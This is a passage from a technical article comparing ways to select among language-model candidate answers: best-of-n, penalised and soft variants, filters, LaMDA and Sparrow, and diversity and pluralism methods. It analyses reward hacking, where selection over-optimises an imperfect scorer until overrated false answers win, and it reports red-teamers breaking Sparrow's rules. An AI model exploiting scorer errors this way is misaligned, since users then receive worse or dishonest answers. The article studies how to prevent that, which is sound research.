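These differences help explain why the two papers don't contradict each other. Win rate measures how often an answer loses, not by how much. A false report loses to "leave it to him" whether its true score is 0.1 or −100. The proof by Huang and colleagues relies on a small set of rare answers whose true quality differs greatly from their scores. These answers can change the average quality a lot, but they decide few comparisons.

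The papers also make different assumptions about the scorer, one about its squared error and the other about its pairwise error. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the ranking, so best-of-n still returns the same answers. A scorer can therefore rank every pair correctly and still have a huge squared error. It can also have a tiny squared error and misrank many pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality. When answers are simply right or wrong, win rate and average quality are equivalent, and both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

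Win rate has some merit for questions about values. Sriraman and Block doubt that a numerical true quality exists when people supply only comparisons, and nobody has measured how much better a driving test is than taking away the keys. But a developer whose priority is to keep the false report from users has to decide how bad that report is, and a win rate doesn't measure that.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that removes the harm from large n. It draws n candidates, keeps the best 1/M of them by score and returns one of those at random. With n = 256 and M = 4, it picks from the best 64. In a large pool, no answer can become more than M times as common as in the generator's output, so the false report's share is about 2% instead of 72%. Sriraman and Block prove that the pessimistic rule can do worse than this variant by an arbitrarily large factor, measured by win rate.

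Their variant still requires a choice of M, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method where developers can tune n. The variant also does little for variety, which is not a goal in either paper. With M = 4, almost all of the remaining answers are B. Even with M = 2, users would get B 60% of the time and A 39%, and C would disappear.

### Penalties for unusual answers

Another remedy still returns the candidate with the highest number but first subtracts a penalty for being unusual. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment*, tried two penalties. The first uses the generator's own probability for the text:

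score(y) − β × ln(1/p(y))

With β = 0 this is best-of-n, and with a very large β it returns the most probable candidate. If each kind of answer in the father's case is one text, and the overrated reports are another with probability 0.005, then at β = 0.1 B scores 0.78, A 0.73, C 0.51 and the overrated report 0.47. B is selected from every pool that contains it, as it would be with a perfect scorer. In real text, ln(1/p) adds up over the tokens, so the penalty is also larger for long replies. The penalty can't be used with commercial models that don't provide their probabilities.

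The second penalty needs only the texts. It uses embeddings to measure how far a candidate lies, on average, from the rest of the pool:

score(y) − (β/n) × Σ [1 − cos(y, y′)]

The sum runs over all candidates y′. A very large β selects the most central answer in the pool. With the invented similarities used earlier (0.85 for two answers with the same idea and 0.71 for two with different ideas), the average distance in a large pool is 0.220 for an A, 0.248 for a B, 0.269 for a C and 0.283 for a D. B outranks the overrated report only if β exceeds 2.9. Above 3.6, A outranks B simply because A is the generator's most common answer. At least with these numbers, the useful range of β is narrow.

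Jinnai and colleagues tested both penalties with up to 128 answers to each of 805 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests, using two generators and three reward models. A stronger reward model, Eurus, stood in for true quality. The embedding penalty beat best-of-n in every combination, while the probability penalty was clearly better in only some. The best β varied with the generator, the data and the scorer, and the researchers chose it using Eurus scores on 1,000 other instructions. The results show closer agreement with Eurus, which isn't quite the same as people liking the answers more.

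Ichihara and colleagues explain why such penalties might work. They show that a version of the probability penalty that samples answers from an adjusted distribution maximises the worst-case score over a range of possible scorer errors. Within that range, the scorer can overrate an answer with probability p by up to β × ln(1/p). With β = 0.1, this is 0.07 for an answer with probability 0.5 and 0.53 for one with probability 0.005, so the penalty guards against larger errors on rarer answers. They also tried a much simpler penalty based on length, which did as well as the earlier ones or better, so some of the benefit may have little to do with how typical an answer is.

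The assumption about rare answers is reasonable, but it can also exclude good new ideas. Suppose the scorer rates D correctly, and the generator occasionally produces a good answer, which is to sell the car and put what it cost each year into an account for taxis. If this answer also has probability 0.005 and deserves its score of 1.0, best-of-4 would return it 2% of the time and best-of-256 72% of the time, the same figures as for the overrated report. With the probability penalty at β = 0.1, its adjusted score would be 0.47, and the family would see it only if the pool held no A, B or C.

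The penalised rule uses only a candidate's score and rarity, which are the same for the good idea and the lie. To treat them differently, a system needs other information, such as a check for dishonest advice. The penalty also puts minority views at a disadvantage. At β = 0.1, it widens C's deficit to A from 0.10 to 0.22, only because the generator writes C less often. The embedding penalty is smaller for an unusual phrasing of familiar advice, but it still lowers the score of an unfamiliar idea, which is close to the opposite of what one would want for questions about values.

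### Combining several scorers

An earlier approach combines several reward models into an ensemble to reduce the errors themselves. Suppose three scorers each independently overrate one D in ten, and the system averages their scores. A report that only one of them overrates gets 0.4, less than any C. Only one D in a thousand is overrated by all three, so best-of-256 would return the false report about 1.3% of the time instead of 72%.

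Reward models trained on the same comparisons, or built from the same base model, are likely to share many mistakes rather than err independently. If half of each scorer's errors are common to all three, best-of-256 still returns the false report 47% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The scores for C may also differ because one scorer gives more weight to the father's freedom. An ensemble that uses the lowest of the three scores as a precaution would mark C down as if this difference were a sign of error.

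### Adapting to the scores of each prompt

Best-of-n and the pessimistic rules each apply a fixed degree of caution to every prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the right degree depends on how the scores are distributed near the top. They call best-of-n optimistic and observe that pessimistic rules often prevent a system from finding outstanding answers. Their analysis favours optimism when very few candidates score near the maximum, because only strong selection will find them. If many do, stronger selection gains little, and the risk of choosing an overrated answer matters more.

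Their method scales the scores to run from 0 to 1, sorts them from highest to lowest, r₁, r₂ and so on, and takes the top K, about the square root of n. It then computes

κ = average over the top K of ln[(1 − r_K+1) / (1 − r_i)]

With 16 candidates, K is 4. Top scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 give κ = 0.34. Scores of 0.999, 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, which are closer to the maximum, give κ = 2.3. The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the typical value of κ across prompts. If κ₀ is 1, α is 1.26 for the first pool and 1.70 for the second.

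Finally, the method picks a candidate at random, with weights that depend on α. Near α = 1 the weights grow exponentially with the score, and at α = 2 they grow only linearly. At one plausible setting, a candidate scoring 0.9 is 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.8 under exponential weights, but 1.1 times as likely under linear ones.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on the same kinds of exam questions that Huang and colleagues used, with up to 1,024 candidates, and on AlpacaFarm. Best-of-n again improved and then declined. The pessimistic rule levelled off early. The adaptive method reached higher true quality than the pessimistic rule and did not decline later as best-of-n did.

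The estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, so it can't be used with the small pools that preserve most variety under best-of-n. It can also be inaccurate when the scores form several clusters, which may well happen when a question has several defensible answers. κ also doesn't measure whether the top answers deserve their scores, so the taxi account and the overrated report would lead to the same κ and the same weights.

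### Choosing n from past outcomes

A developer can also keep ordinary best-of-n and look for a safe n. The scores alone cannot reveal it, since they rise whatever happens to quality. Schweisthal and colleagues use logged data instead: past replies from the plain generator, each with one observed outcome, such as a user's rating. To estimate how best-of-n would have done, they weight each outcome by how much more often best-of-n would return that reply than the generator does. In the notation of the formula for best-of-n, the weight is

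[F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ] / p(y)

With the original, error-free scores and n = 4, a logged B has a weight of 2.5, an A 0.48 and a C 0.01. The method doesn't need p, because it can estimate the ratio by drawing more samples and counting how many score below the logged reply. A second model predicts outcomes to make the estimate steadier, and the logged outcomes correct that model's errors.

The simplest way to use these estimates is to pick the n with the highest one. Schweisthal and colleagues also offer a more cautious rule. For each n, the developer calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over plain sampling, adjusted for comparing several values of n on the same data. The developer then picks the n with the highest bound, or stays with a single sample if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the probability of choosing an n that does worse than plain sampling stays below a level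 the developer sets. In a test on GSM8K with Qwen3.5-4B as the generator and OASST as the scorer, always using 256 candidates often did harm, and the cautious rule led to fewer harmful choices than picking the highest estimate.

The guarantee applies to the average over all prompts, with the same n for every prompt. An n that improves arithmetic and recipes could pass while making the advice about the father worse. The estimates also become imprecise at large n, because they depend increasingly on the few logged replies with very high scores. At n = 256, each overrated report in the father's log would count 145 times. If the log held 200 replies to his question, there would be a 37% chance that none was an overrated report, and the logged outcomes would then not show the harm.

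## Filters and softer selection rules

Best-of-n loses acceptable answers and favours overrated ones because it keeps only the top-scoring candidate. Two gentler designs use the same scores. A filter uses them only to remove bad candidates, while soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores.

### Discarding the worst and drawing from the rest

In the father's case, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes D, the false report, and the system returns one of the remaining answers at random. These answers keep the proportions the generator gave them, so each one's probability is its original probability divided by 0.95. After rounding, users receive A (take the keys) 53% of the time, B (the driving test) 32% and C (leave it to him) 16%.

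The effective number of answers is 2.70, compared with 3.13 for plain sampling and 1.75 for best-of-4. Run-to-run agreement is 0.40. The KL divergence is ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats, which is the smallest possible for a system that never outputs D.

These figures don't depend on n, so a developer can draw candidates one at a time and stop at the first that passes, which takes 1.05 candidates on average in the father's case. The effect of the scorer's mistakes doesn't grow with n either. If the filter wrongly passes one D in ten, the overrated reports are 0.005 out of a surviving 0.955, or 0.5% of what users receive, whereas best-of-256 returned them 72% of the time. The filter doesn't rank the candidates that pass, so an overrated report with a score of 1.0 has no advantage over an honest answer with 0.6.

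A filter that passes a share s of the generator's output can make an answer at most 1/s times as common. Sriraman and Block proposed a variant of best-of-n that is a filter of this kind. It returns a random candidate from the best 1/M of the pool, so its threshold depends on the pool. Their bound on its losses has no term that grows with n, the number of candidates.

A moving threshold avoids the problem that a score of 0.7 may mean different things for different prompts. But it always discards the same share of answers, even when all of them are acceptable, and it can also keep bad ones. If 60% of the answers to a prompt were unacceptable, one-fifth of the best half would still be unacceptable.

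### What a threshold costs

With a filter, a muddled answer that barely passes is as likely to reach the user as a clear one. This matters more for a request to explain a tax form than for a choice between A and C. In the father's case, filtering raises the average score only from 0.78 to 0.82, while best-of-4 raises it to 0.88. By the scorer's own ranking, filtered answers have a win rate of 0.525 against plain samples.

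Someone also has to set the threshold. Any value above 0.1 and up to 0.7 gives the same result for the father, because the invented scores for D and C are far apart. At 0.75 the filter also removes C, and the effective number drops to 1.94. The answers then no longer include the father's right to decide for himself, although nobody judged it unacceptable.

The cutoff becomes even less sharp when scores vary with wording. Suppose the scores of individual phrasings are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 then rejects 16% of Cs, 7% of As and 2% of Bs, and accepts 2% of Ds. A scorer trained on majority preferences will tend to score minority answers closer to the threshold, so this noise causes them to be rejected most often.

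*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports the effects of different thresholds in a filter applied to users' prompts, not to candidate answers. With a stricter threshold, the filter let through fewer harmful prompts but refused more legitimate ones. The scorer separated the two groups well, with an average precision of 0.997 on 970 prompts, but the best threshold for classifying harmful prompts (0.60) still differed from the best threshold for the whole system's decisions (0.74).

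The threshold's effect also depended on the test set. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, few prompts got an answer at most of the thresholds, but on the unsafe part of XSTest, the share of prompts answered rose substantially as the threshold loosened. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the exact threshold hardly matters.

Finally, a filter needs a fallback for pools with no surviving candidates. In the father's case, this happens once in 160,000 pools of four. If the generator wrote acceptable answers only 20% of the time, it would happen in 41% of pools of four and 2.8% of pools of 16. The system can draw again, which preserves the filter's distribution but has no fixed time limit. It can also refuse to answer or send the user to a person. If it instead returns the best of the rejected candidates, the filter no longer guarantees that every answer meets the threshold.

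### LaMDA

Google's LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, combined a filter with best-of-n. The same model wrote and scored the candidates (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). After each candidate, the system appended the name of an attribute, such as "unsafe", and read the probability the model gave to each rating. This needed only a few extra tokens per candidate.

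The system first removed candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and returned the highest. A reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 scores 3.2 and loses to one with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, which scores 3.4. The last two terms guard against empty replies. Sensibleness alone is easy to achieve: a trivial program scored 70% on it by replying "I don't know" to questions and "Ok" to everything else.

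To teach the model what counts as safe, crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, some of them meant to provoke it, and other crowdworkers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives. A reply counted as safe if at least two of three raters found no violation of any objective. On 1,458 held-out turns, mostly provocative, the results for the largest model were:

| Version | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
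|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 88.0% | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Tuned for quality and safety | 94.6% | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% |
| Final LaMDA | 95.2% | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |

The last three columns come from a separate set of 1,477 dialogues. Increasing model size alone improved safety much less. The final 2-billion-parameter version reached 93.8% on safety, well above the pre-trained model with 137 billion parameters.

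The filter alone doesn't explain the improvement over the pre-trained baseline. Thoppilan and colleagues also used the safety and quality scores to select 800,000 turns from 2.5 million and fine-tuned the generator on them, which improved the candidates themselves. The baseline also selected among candidates, drawing 16 and returning the best by a score based on probability and length.

Filtering before ranking is clearly better than using a single score in one respect, because a candidate can't make up for low safety by being interesting. But ranking the remaining candidates brings back the problems of best-of-n. If the filter passes one in ten false reports and the quality ranking happens to put those first, a system with 16 candidates returns a false report 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the filter alone. Variety among the acceptable answers also shrinks, as it does under best-of-n.

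Thoppilan and colleagues openly describe whose values the threshold reflected. They wrote the objectives for a US context, people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers, and nobody studied where the raters disagreed. They conclude that no single set of objectives and training data can accommodate divergent cultural norms. The single safety score also combined all the objectives, so a developer couldn't relax one and keep the others.

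### Sparrow

DeepMind's Sparrow, from the same year, scored rule-following separately from preference but selected replies without a threshold. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They trained one reward model on people's preferences between replies and another to estimate the probability that a conversation follows a given rule.

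For each turn Sparrow drew eight candidates. It wrote four directly and based the other four on fragments of web pages that it had found through Google Search. It returned the candidate with the highest value of

R = [e^P / (e^P + e^P̄)] × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₘ)^(1/m)

Here P is the candidate's preference score, P̄ is the average preference score on a validation set, and R₁ to Rₘ are the estimated probabilities that the candidate follows each of the m rules. The first factor is 0.5 for a candidate with an average preference score and approaches 1 as the score rises. The second is the geometric mean of R₁ to Rₘ.

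When a candidate's total is its preference factor times the geometric mean of its rule scores, a high preference factor can make up for a broken rule, which a hard threshold never allows. This happens easily with 23 rules. Suppose a false report scores 0.1 on one rule, meaning it almost certainly breaks that rule, and 1 on the other 22. Its geometric mean is 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.905, so the violation lowers its total by less than a tenth. With a preference factor of 0.9, its total would be 0.81, and it would beat an honest answer with a preference factor of 0.8 and perfect rule scores. A filter that required at least 0.5 on every rule would remove the false report.

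The formula also treats many small doubts like one large one. A candidate with 0.9 on all 23 rules has a geometric mean of 0.9, slightly worse than the candidate that almost certainly breaks one rule. But a product has the advantage of no hard cutoff. A candidate with 0.49 on one rule loses only 3% of its score, so an imprecise rule model rarely eliminates a good answer by itself.

When people tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Raters found 78% of its answers with evidence both plausible and supported by that evidence. Sparrow's generator had also gone through reinforcement learning on the same two reward models, so these figures describe the combination. The comparisons between versions separate the two to some extent:

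| Generator | With little or no reranking | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla with a prompt | 70% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on good replies | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% | 78% |

The figures are the shares of plausible and supported answers, with uncertainties of two to four percentage points. The reinforcement-learning model in the middle column chose between two candidates, one with evidence and one without. Reranking clearly helped the two trained generators but not the prompted one. People also preferred the replies from all three more often with reranking.

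Separate rules made the raters' labels more consistent. Two raters' agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained rule by rule ranked a violating conversation above a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier trained on the same conversations. In at least 19 of 566 conversations where people looked for any kind of harm, they found one that no rule covered, so a general question still had some use.

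Sparrow was no better than its baselines at resisting attempts to make it break its rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they had collected too little data on these topics, partly to protect the raters, and that web searches often supplied convincing support for bad answers.

They also point out that any check on single answers will miss patterns that are visible only across many answers. A system could obey the rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention a woman when asked about notable scientists. In the father's case, a system that told every family to take the keys would pass the filter every time.

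### Later filters

Anthropic's 2025 procedure for software repairs uses the same two-stage design as LaMDA, but it filters candidates with visible tests instead of a predicted safety score.

*Safety Game* (2025) uses this structure as a baseline and compares it with an alternative that limits the average risk instead of the risk of each candidate. The baseline removed candidates above a fixed risk and returned the most helpful one left. Both methods used the same scores from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier. On the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, the alternative selected a safe response to 419, compared with 338 for the baseline at its best threshold.

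The softer rule sets the probability of returning each candidate so that the expected risk stays within a budget. If the budget is 0.1 and a useful candidate has an estimated risk of 0.3, the system can return it a third of the time, provided the other candidates carry no risk. People judged the additional responses safe, although their estimated risks were between 0.1 and 0.5. No single threshold recovered these responses, presumably because a looser one also admitted unsafe candidates that looked more helpful. When all the candidates had low risk, the two methods and best-of-n gave much the same results.

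This could protect an acceptable answer like C when the scorer is unsure about it. But the estimate may be right, and if a risk of 0.3 means that three in ten such replies are harmful, the budget spreads the harm over many conversations without removing it. A developer might accept that for mildly rude replies but is unlikely to accept it for advice to lie to an authority.

### Soft best-of-n

The designs so far draw a line somewhere or trade one score against another. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a rule without a line. The system draws n candidates as usual and then picks one at random, choosing candidate i with probability

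exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/λ)

where r is the score and the sum runs over the pool. The parameter λ works like the temperature in token sampling, but on whole answers. As λ approaches 0, the rule turns into best-of-n. When λ is very large, every candidate is equally likely and the result is plain sampling.

Suppose the pool is A, C, A, D, with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1, and λ is 0.1. Scoring 0.1 higher then makes a candidate e (about 2.7) times as likely to be picked. The system returns one of the As 84% of the time, C 16% and D 0.04%, whereas best-of-n would always return an A.

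As n grows, the distribution of returned answers approaches

P*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

with p for the generator's distribution and Z for the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the father at λ = 0.1, this limit gives B 59%, A 36%, C 4% and D 0.003%, with an effective number of 2.24. Small pools already come close. With four candidates the figures are B 51%, A 44%, C 6% and D 0.006%, and the effective number is 2.39.

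Best-of-n has no such resting point short of complete agreement. With the soft rule, n mostly determines how closely the output matches the limit, and λ determines what the limit is. The paper bounds the remaining distance by

KL(P* ‖ Pₙ) ≤ ln(1 + V/n)

where Pₙ is the distribution with n candidates and V is the variance of exp(r/λ) under the generator divided by the square of its mean. V is 0.46 for the father, so the bound is 0.11 nats at n = 4 and 0.03 at n = 16. The true distance at n = 4 is only 0.02. For small λ, V can become enormous, because a rare answer with a top score then holds most of the weight and the pool has to contain it.

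The limiting distribution has the highest average score of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the generator. How far best-of-n falls short of it depends on the scores. One of the paper's examples has three answers with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 reaches an average score of 0.24 at a divergence of 0.42 nats, but the best possible average at that divergence is 0.32. Much of best-of-n's divergence comes from replacing the worst answer with the middling one, because it selects by rank, regardless of how much better the third answer is. In the father's case, where A and B are close, best-of-4 is within 0.001 of the best possible average.

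Unlike best-of-n, the soft rule needs scores on a meaningful scale, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt has no effect, because the constant cancels out in the formula. This is an advantage over a fixed threshold, which depends on where the developer sets the zero point.

The Bradley-Terry scale makes λ = 1 a natural setting. In the earlier example where 60% of labellers preferred M to N, the gap in scores was 0.41, and e^0.41 is about 1.5. From a pool with one M and one N, the soft rule with λ = 1 therefore returns M 60% of the time, matching the labellers. But this setting returns the false report, D, far too often. D scores only 0.8 below B, so it would still reach 2.5% of users in the father's case, half as many as under plain sampling. Applying a filter at 0.5 before the soft rule with λ =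 1 removes D and returns A 52% of the time, B 34% and C 14%.

Softness also limits over-optimisation only if λ is large enough. Suppose again that the scorer gives one D in ten a score of 1.0. At λ = 0.1 the limiting share of false reports is 2.6%, but at λ = 0.02 it is 71%. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, the soft rule improved at first and then lost true quality, as best-of-n did. They attribute this to the penalty for distorting the generator's distribution, which can grow with 1/λ², so strong steering with exponential weights exposes the system to the scorer's errors.

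### Selecting block by block

All these rules judge complete answers. A system can instead divide an answer into blocks, such as sentences or reasoning steps, draw several candidates for the next block, keep one and continue from there. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares the two approaches in a simplified model. (Its own term for selecting whole answers is "blockwise", because it treats the entire text as one block.)

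In the model, an answer has m parts drawn independently from the same distribution, and its score is the average of the scores of its parts. The average of many independent parts is seldom far from its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a whole answer exceeds the expected score by ε is at most

e^(−2mε²)

so a pool needs on the order of e^(2mε²) answers or more to be likely to contain one. The number grows exponentially with length.

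Suppose each sentence is good with probability 0.5, and the developer wants at least 80% good sentences. The average number of whole answers needed to find one is:

| Sentences in the answer | Whole answers needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18 |
| 20 | 169 |
| 50 | 84,000 |
| 100 | 1.8 billion |

Selecting sentence by sentence takes three drafts of each sentence. The chance that at least one of the three is good is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, however long the answer is. A 50-sentence answer therefore takes 150 sentence drafts, while selecting from 84,000 complete answers takes more than four million sentences. Selecting whole answers is wasteful because it discards good sentences along with bad ones.

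The same contrast holds for the soft rule. If a program could sample exactly from the limiting distribution, choosing whole answers at λ and choosing parts at m × λ would give the same results, because each part contributes 1/m of the total score. With a finite pool, choosing whole answers requires exponentially more candidates to get equally close to that distribution.

The paper states that real text breaks both assumptions, because sentences depend on what came before and good sentences don't necessarily add up to a good answer. Selecting by parts also requires a scorer that can judge unfinished text and run at every step. This approach is best suited to reasoning problems, because developers have trained process reward models that score each step. A related method by Puri and colleagues keeps several partial solutions in progress and redistributes them according to their scores, which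 reduces the risk of committing to one too early.

For advice about values, the main concern is early commitment. If the first sentence settles whether the reply is about safety or independence, choosing it from four drafts narrows the range of advice as much as best-of-4 on whole answers, but before the scorer has seen any of the argument. If the position emerges gradually, the effects of selection accumulate. Best-of-4 on whole answers can make an answer at most 4 times as common, while best-of-4 on each of five sentences can make it up to 4⁵, or 1,024, times as common. The upper bound on the KL divergence rises from 0.64 to 3.2 nats. Block-by-block selection saves computation because a few drafts per sentence can select as strongly as a very large pool of whole answers, but this strength also makes it risky.

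### The rules compared

In the table, the soft rule uses λ = 0.1 and a large pool. The last column shows how often users receive a false report when the scorer overrates one D in ten. With an accurate scorer, the filter preserves the most variety of the rules that remove D almost completely, and it has the fewest false reports when the scorer makes mistakes. Best-of-4 has a better average score than the filter, and the soft rule falls between them. None of the rules raises C above the 16% it gets from the filter, because the filter only rescales the generator's preferences, while the others also apply the scorer's, which put C third.

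| Rule | A | B | C | D | Effective number | Run-to-run agreement | KL (nats) | Average score | D with a faulty scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 3.13 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.78 | 5.0% |
| Best-of-4 | 24% | 76% | 0.16% | 0.0006% | 1.75 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 2.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 0.3% | 99.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 7.7% |
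| Filter at 0.5 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 0 | 2.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.5% |
| Soft rule | 36% | 59% | 4% | 0.003% | 2.24 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 2.6% |

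## Returning several answers, or answers in proportion to people's views

The rules compared so far all return one answer. A daughter who is told to take her father's keys doesn't learn that the system also drafted a case for leaving the decision to him. A system could instead show her several candidates, or return one chosen according to her own values or a survey of public opinion.

### Choosing answers that differ

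The simplest way to return three answers is to take the three with the highest scores. Suppose the pool for the father's case contains two versions of B (the driving test), scored 0.90 and 0.89, one A (take the keys), scored 0.80, and one C (leave it to him), scored 0.70. The top three are B, B and A, so the user reads the same advice twice and never sees C.

Maximal marginal relevance avoids this by penalising repetition. Carbonell and Goldstein proposed it in 1998 for reordering search results, and according to *MUSS* (2025) it is one of the most popular ways to balance relevance and diversity. The rule takes the highest-scoring candidate first. It then repeatedly adds the candidate with the highest value of

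w × score − (1 − w) × similarity to the nearest answer already chosen

Suppose w is 0.7, and similarity is 0.9 between two answers of the same kind and 0.3 between different kinds. After the rule has taken the B with 0.90, the values are:

| Candidate | Value for the second place | Value for the third place |
|---|---|---|
| B (0.89) | 0.623 − 0.27 = 0.353 | 0.353 |
| A (0.80) | 0.560 − 0.09 = 0.470 | already chosen |
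| C (0.70) | 0.490 − 0.09 = 0.400 | 0.400 |

The rule returns B, A and C. If w is above 0.76, the other B replaces C, and if w is above 0.87, the rule picks B, B and A, just as the scores alone would. There is no obvious way to set w. *Constrained Dominant Sets for Multimodal Document Question Answering* (2026) reports the best result from four weights between 0.3 and 0.9 on a document retrieval test, but a developer can choose a weight this way only where some measure shows which set is best.

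A low weight has a worse effect, because it can let in a false answer that differs from the others. If w is 0.4 and the pool contains the two Bs, the A and a false report (D) with a score of 0.1, the rule returns B, A and D. A filter applied beforehand would remove D, but the rule would then fill the third place with the other B, because it returns a fixed number of answers whether or not the pool holds that many good ones.

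### Drawing a set at random

A determinantal point process is the probabilistic counterpart. It gives every possible set of answers a probability and draws one set. The probability of a set S is proportional to

(product of the scores in S) × det(similarities between the answers in S)

For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0.19 for two Bs and 0.91 for two answers of different kinds, so the process seldom picks near-duplicates together. If each answer is an arrow whose direction represents its meaning, the determinant is the squared volume that the arrows span. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) uses the same idea to measure how diverse a model's answers are.

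A draw of three from the four candidates above contains one answer of each kind 79% of the time, compared with 45% without the determinant. Unlike maximal marginal relevance, the process can return a different set from the same pool on each run.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tests this on pools of language-model outputs, using the generator's own probability in place of a score. A variant that searches for the most probable set produced more diverse sets of ten continuations of web text than plain sampling, with almost no loss of quality. The random version did less well, and at intermediate levels of diversity it fell behind a simple alternative that sorts the pool into clusters and returns the most probable text from each.

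The test closest to a question with several defensible answers used ambiguous database requests. "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office" can mean that the managers work in New York or that the employees do. On average, the pools contained at most 42% of the valid readings, and both versions found only about half of those.

On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the most diverse sets of ten solutions contained at least one correct solution for 91.5% of problems, compared with 92.5% for plain sampling. But the share of individual solutions that were correct fell from 68% to 50%. That drop may be acceptable in arithmetic, where a later check can discard the wrong solutions, but a user who reads all ten pieces of advice about her father would see the bad ones too.

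Both methods also depend on how the system measures similarity. Opposite recommendations may have similar embeddings because they share a topic and most of their words, and the system would then penalize them as near-duplicates.

### Three forms of pluralism

A varied set doesn't necessarily represent the values people hold. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of pluralism, and each one asks something different of a selection rule:

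| Form | What the system should do | What selection needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Present every reasonable answer | A test of reasonableness, and room for more than one answer |
| Steerable | Answer from a stated perspective | The user's values, and a separate rating of each candidate on each value |
| Distributional | Give each answer as often as a chosen population would | The population's proportions, and a random choice that reproduces them |

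### Showing the range of reasonable answers

In political science, the Overton window is the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues extend the idea to answers in general. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers can add restrictions, such as safety. A system is Overton-pluralistic if it returns all the reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one reply.

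For the father, that means A, B and C but not D. Filtering the candidates and removing duplicates would return these three, provided the pool contains them all. This happens 28% of the time with a pool of four and 92% of the time with a pool of 16. Drawing more candidates therefore gives the user more variety with this method, whereas under best-of-n it gives her less.

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, create the variety deliberately instead of waiting for it to turn up in random samples. Their system starts from a list of 31 values, which includes benevolence, individualism, utilitarianism, Ubuntu and karma. A classifier rates how relevant each value is to the prompt, and the system keeps the top six. For each of these it generates one answer while pushing the model's internal state towards that value:

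new state = old state + λ × direction for the value

The number λ sets the strength of the push. Zheng and colleagues find the directions by comparing the model's internal states on texts that express a value and texts that oppose it. A second model then combines the six answers into a summary for Overton pluralism. For the steerable form, it uses the answer that best fits the requested value, and for the distributional form, it merges the answers' probabilities.

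To test the summaries, they used a set of health dilemmas and measured the percentage of the relevant values that each reply covered. The table compares the unmodified model, a rival method named Ethos that prompts the model to play different people, and VISPA with six random values and with six chosen ones:

| Model writing the reply | Unmodified | Ethos | VISPA, random values | VISPA, chosen values |
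|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 30.2 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 44.3 | 36.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 25.4 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 35.3 |

VISPA covers more values than the unmodified model in every row, but still less than half of them. Random values produce most of the gain in all four rows, although Zheng and colleagues stress the importance of choosing relevant ones. Writing separate answers based on different values seems to matter more than which values the system picks.

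One of their own examples shows how the system can fail to choose relevant values. The prompt is about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, and the reference values are protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. The system chose benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement, none of which directly concerns property or the environment.

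*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to cover several views without a separate summariser, which removes the selection step.

### Selecting by a stated profile

A steerable system returns one answer, but which one depends on the user's values. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, built a selection rule for this. A language model reads all the candidates together and rates each one from 0 to 1 on every attribute of interest, with five similar rated examples in the prompt. The system then returns the candidate whose ratings are closest to the user's target:

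distance = √Σ (rating − target)²

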